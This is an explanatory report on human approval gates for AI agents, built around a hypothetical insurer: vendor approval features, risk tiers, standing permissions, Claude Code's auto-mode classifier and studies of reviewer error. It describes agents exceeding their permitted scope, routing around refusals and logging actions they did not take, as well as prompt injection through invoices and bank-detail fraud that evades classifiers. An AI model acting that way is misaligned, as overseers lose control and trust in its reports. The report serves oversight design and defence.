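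A reviewer's answer can also approve later tool calls that the reviewer never sees. The Strands toolkit has an optional "trust" answer, which lets the agent use the same tool again without asking. When Jinno gave this answer for one file deletion, the agent deleted two more files without asking. The permission still applied after Jinno saved the session in AgentCore and restarted the program. Because it covers the tool whatever the arguments are, a clerk who trusted "issue_payment" for a bill of 1,480 would also have approved a later payment of 48,000. Developers can exclude a tool from this option, and the insurer should do so for payments.

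### When nobody answers

A gate that stops an agent also has to work when reviewers are ill, busy or asleep. Step Functions can pause a workflow "indefinitely", according to Serverless Land's *Wait for callback*, but AWS Fundamentals points out that a workflow without a time limit can remain stuck for up to a year, the longest the service lets one run. The owner of the scraped car would probably complain sooner, but the insurer shouldn't rely on complaints to find out that its clerks have missed a request.

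An approval request with a time limit needs a plan for what happens when it expires. AWS's sample workflow stops after an hour and does not contact a second reviewer. If the agent requested a payment at 16:30 on a Friday, after the clerk had left, the request would expire at 17:30. On Monday she would find an email about a workflow that had already stopped, and the garage would still be unpaid.

AWS recommends setting a time limit on the approval step and adding a rule for requests that exceed it. The workflow can notify another reviewer, alert a manager or default to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. For example, the insurer could give the first clerk two working hours, pass the request to a second clerk for another two, and then alert the claims manager. The payment would stay on hold throughout.

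If the insurer instead paid every claim that its clerks had not answered within four hours, the clerks would be on the loop at best, because all the payments would go out on a day when nobody opened the queue.

Blocking can also cause harm. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* discusses food aid in the United States, where a bad decision can cause a family to lose its benefits. A request that expires in a reviewer's inbox could have the same effect. The insurer should therefore count expired requests separately from rejected ones. Step Functions makes this possible by recording a "TaskTimedOut" entry in the workflow's history when a callback step exceeds its own time limit, according to AWS's *SendTaskHeartbeat*.

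Other features leave more of this to the customer. With user confirmation and return of control, the customer's application has to detect that nobody has answered and decide what to do. Google's instructions for tool confirmation do not include a time limit. During the preview of multistage approvals, Microsoft had not yet added reminders or a way for reviewers to delegate requests. A reviewer who went on holiday for two weeks could hold up a claim for that long unless the customer had made other arrangements.

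The software also has to keep a record of what it was waiting for. Customers who program their own agents on AgentCore have to keep them responding to regular health checks. If the program does nothing but wait for the reviewer, it cannot respond, and AgentCore ends the session after 15 minutes. AWS tells developers to handle the wait separately. Jinno shut down an agent during a pause, rebuilt it from its saved state and completed the deletion, showing that a saved approval request can survive the loss of the agent.

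Google's tool confirmation does not yet work with two of ADK's services for storing sessions, one that uses a database and one that uses Vertex AI. This probably makes it less suitable for approvals that take days. If a customer uses ADK's feature for resuming stopped agents, the person's answer must also include the ID of the original run. Google warns that the system otherwise starts a new run with that answer.

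Even if the pause lasts as long as it should, the facts may change in the meantime. By Monday, the garage might have sent a corrected invoice, or a colleague might have paid the claim by hand. After the clerk approves, the insurer's software should check the claim again before sending the money. If anything important has changed, it should request approval again.

### A chain of agents

So far, one agent has handled the whole claim. The insurer could instead have one agent read the invoice, another check the cover, and a third make the payment, with a supervisor agent coordinating them. A clerk who approves the payment would then see only the last step. If the second agent checked the wrong policy, the payment request could still look normal.

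Bedrock Agents passes on little information in this situation, according to AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*. When an agent lower in the chain returns control, the customer's application receives the usual function name and parameters, plus the agent's ID and name. The clerk could find out which agent requested the payment but not what the others did beforehand. The insurer would have to collect that history from its own records or AWS's logs.

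AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, a summary of a talk by AWS employee Dhiraj Mahapatro, acknowledges that in such a system "no single person can reason about every possible execution path". Mahapatro proposes adding checkpoints where people can verify an outcome before the system continues, and he demonstrated one between two agents. In the insurer's case, a clerk could confirm that the policy covers the damage before the payment agent starts. She would have a narrower question to answer, and any error she caught would not yet have spread to later steps.

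The talk also covered LangGraph, a toolkit that can pause between steps and show the reviewer the current state of the task. The reviewer can approve the next step, send the task down another path or correct a value. If the clerk noticed that an agent had recorded the car as a van, she could fix the record, and the next agent would use the corrected version. If she could only approve or reject the payment, she would have to reject it and hope the agents got it right the next time.

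Each checkpoint takes up clerks' time, so the insurer has to choose which ones are worth having. It also has to know what each approval covers, because AgentCore's harness lets one agent use another as a tool. If the supervisor agent requests permission to run a tool called "process_claim", a clerk might think she is approving a routine check. But if that tool is an agent that can make payments, her approval also lets it pay, unless the insurer has put a separate gate on "issue_payment".

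## Deciding which actions need a person

If the insurer put an approval gate on everything its agents do, it would need far more clerks than it could sensibly employ. Suppose the agents take 20,000 actions a day, counting every look-up, note, email and payment, and a clerk needs 90 seconds to judge each one (these figures are invented). Reviewing everything would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 clerks working eight hours each. If the insurer sent only 3% of the actions to people, reviewing those 600 would take 15 hours, which two clerks could just about manage.

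The other 19,400 actions would go ahead without a person reviewing them. If one in 1,000 of those is harmful, about 19 harmful actions a day would go unseen, however good the clerks are. The insurer's ability to catch harmful actions would then depend mainly on the rule that picks the 3% for review. Suppose 60 of the day's 20,000 actions are harmful. A rule that lets 19 through sends the other 41 to a clerk, whereas a random 3% would include about two harmful ones.

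### AWS's sorting rule

AWS sets out a rule for deciding which actions need a person in its Agentic AI Lens, guidance for customers who build agents. The rule is meant to pause an agent only where a person's judgement changes the outcome. It puts each action in a risk tier, a class of actions that all need the same level of approval. As a baseline, an agent may read data without approval. A low-risk write, such as a small change to a record, needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need "stricter approval", which can mean a single reviewer, several reviewers or a check through a separate channel, such as a phone call. Because a single reviewer is enough, a customer could follow the baseline and still give a payment no more review than a small change to a record.

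The tier depends on the action and what it affects, but also on how often such requests arrive, the time of day, where they come from and any recent anomalies. A payment of 300 at noon might need approval from one clerk, while the same payment at three in the morning might need approval from two if it is the tenth in an hour.

AWS does not want a language model to make the final decision on the tier. If a model reads a garage's invoice to rate the risk, hidden text that describes the payment as routine could influence its rating. A rule that compares the amount with 1,000 doesn't read the invoice, so the text cannot affect it. AWS accepts a model's rating as an extra input if fixed rules check it. The insurer could, for example, let a model move an action into a stricter tier but never into a looser one.

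People can learn fixed rules and evade them. A fraudster who knows that bills above 1,000 go to a clerk can send one for 990. AWS tells customers to review their approval figures periodically and adjust the tiers, but the warning signs it mentions are tired reviewers and inefficiency, not evasion. Those figures cover only the 600 actions people saw, so the insurer would also have to sample the other 19,400, as it does with claim forms.

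A second page of the same guidance, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions are "autonomous". For medium-risk actions, labeled "notify", the agent goes ahead and an operator is told, so a human is on the loop at best. High-risk or irreversible actions, labeled "approve", need human approval. The customer writes the tiers as policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, and AgentCore enforces them at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

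The two schemes differ on whether small changes need a reviewer. If 4,000 of the insurer's 20,000 daily actions are notes on claim files, the first scheme requires a person to review each one, which takes 100 hours a day. The second allows them without review. The insurer can only get down to 3% if it follows the second scheme for notes.

### Six of the insurer's actions

Here is how six actions come out under each scheme.

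| Action | Tier by type of action | Tier by impact and reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a policy | No approval | Autonomous |
| Add a note to a claim | One reviewer | Autonomous |
| Email a driver to ask for a photograph | Stricter approval | Notify |
| Pay a garage 1,480 | Stricter approval | Approve |
| Delete a duplicate claim | Stricter approval | Approve |
| Change a garage's bank account number | One reviewer, if it counts as low-risk | Autonomous or notify, if it counts as reversible |

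Some of these placements depend on how the insurer has built its systems. For example, if it keeps deleted claims for 30 days, a clerk can restore one, so deletion could move down a tier in the second scheme.

The change of account number is the dangerous one, although it looks harmless on its own because garages do change banks and a clerk can restore the old number. Suppose a fraudster writes to the insurer in the garage's name and gives a new account, and the agent updates the record. A genuine invoice then arrives for a genuine repair, and the agent asks to pay it. The clerk sees the right car, the right amount and an account number that matches the one on file only because the agent has just updated the record.

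Arcjet, a security vendor, describes the same pattern, in which a message changes the bank details, a payment to that account follows, and each tool call looks reasonable by itself. A rule that sorts actions one at a time will miss it. The insurer could add a rule that sends any payment to an account changed in the past 30 days to a reviewer, who must first phone the garage on the number it had before the change. The rule should take the date of the change from the garage's record, because a fraudster can wait until the agent has started another task. The payment limit should apply to the running total on each claim, because four payments of 300 would each stay below a limit of 1,000.

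Even look-ups can be part of a harmful sequence. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance, written with three AWS security specialists, that risk is concentrated in agents that can access sensitive data, can communicate externally and are exposed to untrusted content. The insurer's agent meets all three conditions because it reads policy records, sends emails and opens invoices from strangers. An invoice with hidden instructions could make the agent look up a customer's address and email it to someone. Neither scheme requires approval for the look-up, so the insurer has to stop the email or limit what the agent can do.

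### Standing permissions

A standing permission is one approval that covers later actions of the same kind. AWS calls it a persistent trust grant and considers it useful for routine work. If the insurer pays the same towing firm 40 times a day, a standing permission saves an hour of daily review.

A clerk who grants a standing permission approves payments that nobody has requested yet, perhaps after seeing a single example, whereas at a gate she judges one payment with the invoice in front of her. If the firm later starts billing for tows that never happened, the permission covers those payments too, and no clerk checks them.

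AWS therefore advises customers to tie each permission to a specific command, resource or form of request, record it, and make it revocable. Higher-risk actions should either be ineligible for such permission or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. Permission to pay the towing firm might cover one payment per claim, up to 150, to the firm's present account, and expire after 30 days. If the account number changed, the permission would no longer apply.

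AWS warns against permissions without such limits because they "remove human oversight from an entire class of operations". Yet the "trust" answer in AWS's own Strands toolkit appears to grant one. Microsoft is developing a version with a time limit, according to a roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026). It will let a person approve a Copilot Studio agent's tool call once, approve it for the session or deny it. A session limit alone restricts neither the amount nor the payee, so it would be a poor fit for an agent that pays 300 claims in one session.

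People readily grant broad permissions when software offers them. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It is also available through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. 5% of users had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is hardly narrower than allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. These users are mostly programmers at their own machines, and claims clerks may be more careful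 with the insurer's money.

### AI approvals in Copilot Studio

Some products replace the human reviewer with a language model. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio's AI approvals, a person writes the criteria, such as rejecting any expense report above $500 that lacks a manager's prior approval. The customer supplies the documents, and the model approves or rejects each request and gives a reason. Customers can combine these AI stages with human ones.

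The insurer should not use AI Approvals to decide claims. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* states that the feature was not designed for high-stakes decisions such as insurance claims, loans and medical authorisations. It recommends the feature for routine matters such as travel requests and time off. It also warns that the model cannot ask clarifying questions, does not learn from earlier cases and may misread an instruction like "approve if reasonable". Instructions hidden in a document can also override the approval criteria.

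In Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, readers build a process in which a manager reviews only some claims. An employee enters an amount and uploads a receipt. The model checks the claim against the expenses policy and four reasons for rejection: a date outside the policy's period, a category that the policy does not allow, a missing or unclear receipt, and an amount over a limit. If the model approves a claim of more than €300, the claim goes to a manager. Smaller claims that the model approves are marked "Approved" without anyone seeing them.

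The €300 condition is a fixed rule, as AWS recommends, but it relies on a number the employee typed. Someone with a receipt for €99 could enter €299 and avoid the manager. The four reasons for rejection don't explicitly require the model to compare the amount with the receipt, although a careful model might do so anyway. The request sent to managers contains the employee's name, the amount and the stated reason, but not the receipt or the model's explanation.

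### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code sends many of the agent's actions to a second language model, the classifier, instead of asking the user. Fixed rules take precedence over the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a "deny" rule blocks an action outright, and an "ask" rule for a particular command always prompts the user.

Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely and edit files within the project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

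The model checks an action in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again in the second stage and reasons step by step before deciding. At both stages it must judge whether the user authorised the specific action, so a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

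The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where hostile instructions would usually arrive. This partly answers AWS's objection to language models, because the classifier does not read the web page or file that may have misled the agent. However, without those results, the classifier cannot always check facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

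When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software brings in the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Cloud customers need to check which mode they are in. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, but its *Choose a permission mode* lists manual mode as the starting point for sessions through Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 starts in auto mode "on every plan", though this may not cover those cloud sessions. An administrator can rule out auto mode by switching it off for the whole organisation.

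### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' real tool calls, on real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send data out.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

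The second stage removes nearly all the wrong blocks but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

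Suppose a classifier with these error rates checked the insurer's 19,400 unreviewed actions. It would stop about 16 of the 19 harmful ones, but it would also block about 78 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Reviewing every block would take clerks a little over two extra hours a day, which seems worthwhile. But the insurer cannot assume that error rates measured on programming would hold for claims.

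Anthropic's figures do not even hold for every kind of programming. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. Part of the reason was its sorting rule, which lets edits to project files skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something, and the agent often used them to get the same result when the usual command was unavailable. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different workload and see no contradiction. At a miss rate of 81%, the insurer's classifier would stop only three or four of the 19 harmful actions.

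Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The company reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, but cautions against expecting the same rate in ordinary use. It also reports that, in an experiment, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human approvers did.

A harder problem is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another a script redefines the command so that it deletes the source code. Neither a person nor a model can tell the two apart from the command alone.

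Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a user-requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, 62.7% still did, but they used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own version may perform differently. Their alternative runs the command in a sealed copy of the project, shows a model what changed, and then keeps or undoes the changes. This reduced harm to 7.8% of tasks and blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, harm was just as rare, but 61.8% of the harmless tasks were blocked.

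The insurer could use this idea for a tool such as "close_month", which triggers payments that a clerk couldn't predict from its name. It could run the tool on a copy of its records and show the clerk the list of payments before any are made. The copy must have no connection to the bank, because restoring the records would not recover money already sent.

### When a person only writes the criteria

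A person who only writes the criteria, for example by setting a confidence threshold, is not in the loop for the cases a model then approves. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, this person has causal power over the process but no knowledge of the individual decision.

A person's control over auto mode also depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The criteria are ordinary sentences that a classifier has to interpret. As Anthropic explains, a company can tell the classifier to block database changes made outside an approved tool, but an individual developer can add an exception that overrides this "soft" rule. If a company writes its own list of blocks and leaves out one keyword, it discards the built-in list. If a user says "don't push until I review" during a long session, the instruction can disappear when the software shortens the conversation. The company needs a fixed "ask"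 rule for any action that must have a person's approval.

The person who writes the criteria can also check the decisions afterwards, but the software may direct her to the wrong ones. Claude Code keeps a list of recently denied actions, usually explained only as "Blocked by classifier". The list helps her find rules that are too strict, but it doesn't include harmful actions that the classifier allowed. Copilot Studio logs all of a model's decisions, including approvals, so a customer can at least read a sample of approved requests.

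Suppose the insurer's claims manager has a model approve windscreen claims below 400 if the invoice comes from a listed garage. One of those garages starts charging 390 to repair every small chip. Each claim meets her criteria, so the model approves it. She can stop this by changing the criteria, but first she has to read enough approved claims to notice what the garage is doing, and by then the insurer has paid the earlier ones.

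## How well reviewers catch errors under load

Under the insurer's rules, clerks review 600 of its agents' 20,000 daily actions, and 41 of those 600 are harmful. The number of harmful actions they stop depends on how well busy people judge a long run of mostly harmless requests. In a test with 1,053 people, reviewers stopped fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. In two smaller studies, which had fewer requests but many more bad ones, reviewers stopped roughly half of the bad requests.

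### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The company thinks many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Both careful and careless reviewers can have high approval rates. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 payment requests that an insurer's clerks review are wrong. A perfect clerk rejects those 20 and approves 98%. A clerk who rejects 20 at random without reading anything also approves 98%, but on average she stops fewer than one of the wrong payments.

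Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how many dangerous single actions they miss.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study that measured whether people catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

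Of the 1,053 testers, 910 (86.4%) approved the command and 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the human tester or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two would have stopped 943 commands in this test, only six more than auto mode alone.

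With this many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The figure may not apply to claims clerks, though, because the testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. A clerk who has to answer for a bad payment might therefore do better than the hired testers did.

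Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. It does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test. Those figures matter because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. On tasks where the permitted scope was unclear, Ji and colleagues found that the classifier missed most of the dangerous actions it checked.

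Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that people tire of confirming actions and thinks auto mode is the better option. But he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it resists hostile instructions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

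### Studies with more bad requests

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who do not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who approved every action individually stopped 59.6% of these oversteps.

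Some of the seven actions were ones a user might welcome. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven participants let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants stopped 68% of the actions.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent then asks to send the auditor, an approved recipient, a file containing the raw invoice rows. The 20 participants who saw only a short description of each action stopped 45% of the unsafe requests.

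| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests per person | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The testers did worst, even though their dangerous command was meant to be obvious and some unsafe requests in the other studies were subtle. So the difficulty of the cases probably doesn't explain the gap. The rarity of bad requests or the number of prompts might explain it, but the studies also used different people and tasks.

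People also struggle to check work that an agent has already finished. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. When they used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and a participant believed it although the basket contained only two.

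In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the problem when the defect made a check fail visibly, but when the code passed the checks anyway, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Many had looked at the code, but their own checks were too general to reveal the defect.

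A claims clerk is usually in this harder position. If a payment to the wrong account goes through, nothing on her screen turns red.

### Automation bias

A reviewer can miss an error for at least four reasons: automation bias, approval fatigue, the rarity of errors, and pressure to keep work moving. They often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A clerk might miss a wrong date because Textract flagged only the amount, or approve a payment of 14,800 because the agent proposed it. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

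*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that researchers can separate this bias from ordinary mistakes by counting how often people give up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the system. This count excludes mistakes people would have made anyway, such as a clerk misreading an invoice.

Experts are vulnerable too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. More experienced radiologists did better but were still affected. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which recruiters read CVs less carefully and performed worse with a high-quality AI than with a deliberately imperfect one. If the same happened at the insurer, a more accurate agent could make the clerks worse at spotting its remaining mistakes.

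Reviewers who know about automation bias can still be prone to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of doctors who had completed a course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the course took 20 hours, and the 44 doctors then diagnosed six fictitious patients. All of them could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice available to half of them. Those doctors scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points less. About 30% of the doctors never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The course did not stop the planted errors from lowering scores, but the trial does not show whether it helped, because all the doctors had taken it.

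### Approval fatigue

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, which builds up over a series of requests, is a plausible reason for the decline, but testers who clicked through that many prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If the insurer's clerks behaved like the testers, giving them more breaks might raise the share of harmful payments they stop from 5% to 17%, which is still poor.

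Suppose each of the insurer's two clerks handles 300 requests a day and catches 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 and 5% among the rest. They would catch 7% overall and stop about three of the day's 41 harmful actions.

Some people respond to repeated approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they do not show how often review prevents it.

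### Rare errors

Even a rested and careful reviewer tends to miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, and researchers have since found it in X-ray reading and baggage screening. Training does not remove the effect. A 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, listed in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), found that newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

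One reason is that the same clue means less when errors are rare. Suppose 60% of wrong payments come with an odd-looking invoice, and so do 5% of correct ones. If a share *p* of all payments is wrong, the chance that a payment with an odd invoice is wrong is

0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

When half of all payments are wrong, a payment with an odd invoice has a 92% chance of being wrong. When 2% are wrong, the chance is only 20%. A clerk who goes by the more likely answer would therefore refuse the odd invoice in the first case and pay it in the second. That would make sense if both mistakes cost the same, but paying a fraudster 5,000 costs the insurer much more than a phone call to a garage.

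*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students decided which white blood cells in a set of pictures were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. The researchers had told the students the proportion in advance, so the misses did not come from a wrong idea of how common cancerous cells were.

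A reviewer's value can therefore fall as an agent improves. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, and the clerks' catch rate falls from 70% to 40% as a result. Per 1,000 payments, the errors that get through fall from 30 to 12, so the insurer is better off. But the clerks now stop 8 errors instead of 70 for the same amount of reading.

### Pressure to keep work moving

A reviewer under pressure may notice something odd and approve the request anyway. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said of being rushed, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done". According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. So the insurer should not treat a clerk's 200 approvals in a row as evidence that the agent needs less review.

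Refusing can also seem pointless. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

The evidence on pressure comes mostly from interviews, and *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that time pressure may increase automation bias in some tasks but not in others. Still, better screens are unlikely to help a clerk whose manager counts only closed claims, because she needs permission to take more time.

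Misleading content can also deceive an approver, and people rarely notice when it does, according to research that Hossain and colleagues cite.

### Does a person plus an AI beat either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in decision tasks. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

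*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the newest of those experiments, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall loss or gain, which might have meant that the problem was fading.

Later work suggests that it was not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each step.

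In most of these experiments, people used AI to help them produce an answer, which is closer to correcting a Textract reading than to vetoing a payment. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 readings, of which 30 are wrong. If she corrects 15 of them but changes 20 correct readings by mistake, the insurer ends up with 35 errors instead of 30.

Review works better when the person knows something that the AI does not. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although comparisons between studies cannot prove that the division of work was the cause. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Cases where the person caught an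 agent's error made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments. These figures leave out errors that nobody caught.

Pathologists did well in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI showed them a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 cases. The researchers concluded that a pathologist had adopted the AI's error and lost accuracy as a result in only 12 of those 120. In the first part of the trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with the AI as without it. Like the insurer's clerks, the pathologists dealt with rare errors, but they were experts and had the evidence in front of them.

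### Fewer requests and better information

Yan's study did not find that sending reviewers fewer requests helped them stop more excessive actions. In one group, a model handled the actions it considered safe and passed on the rest, so participants saw 10 requests instead of 18. They stopped 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the 59.6% stopped by participants who saw all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study does not rule out a benefit over a full working day.

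Another group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. Most of their rules were set to "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

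The evidence is stronger for giving reviewers better information. Most approval prompts in current products show only a one-line command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Hossain and colleagues compared a short description with three fuller displays, each shown to 20 people.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
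|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may have helped further, but the estimate is also consistent with no effect. Rearranging made no difference for unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

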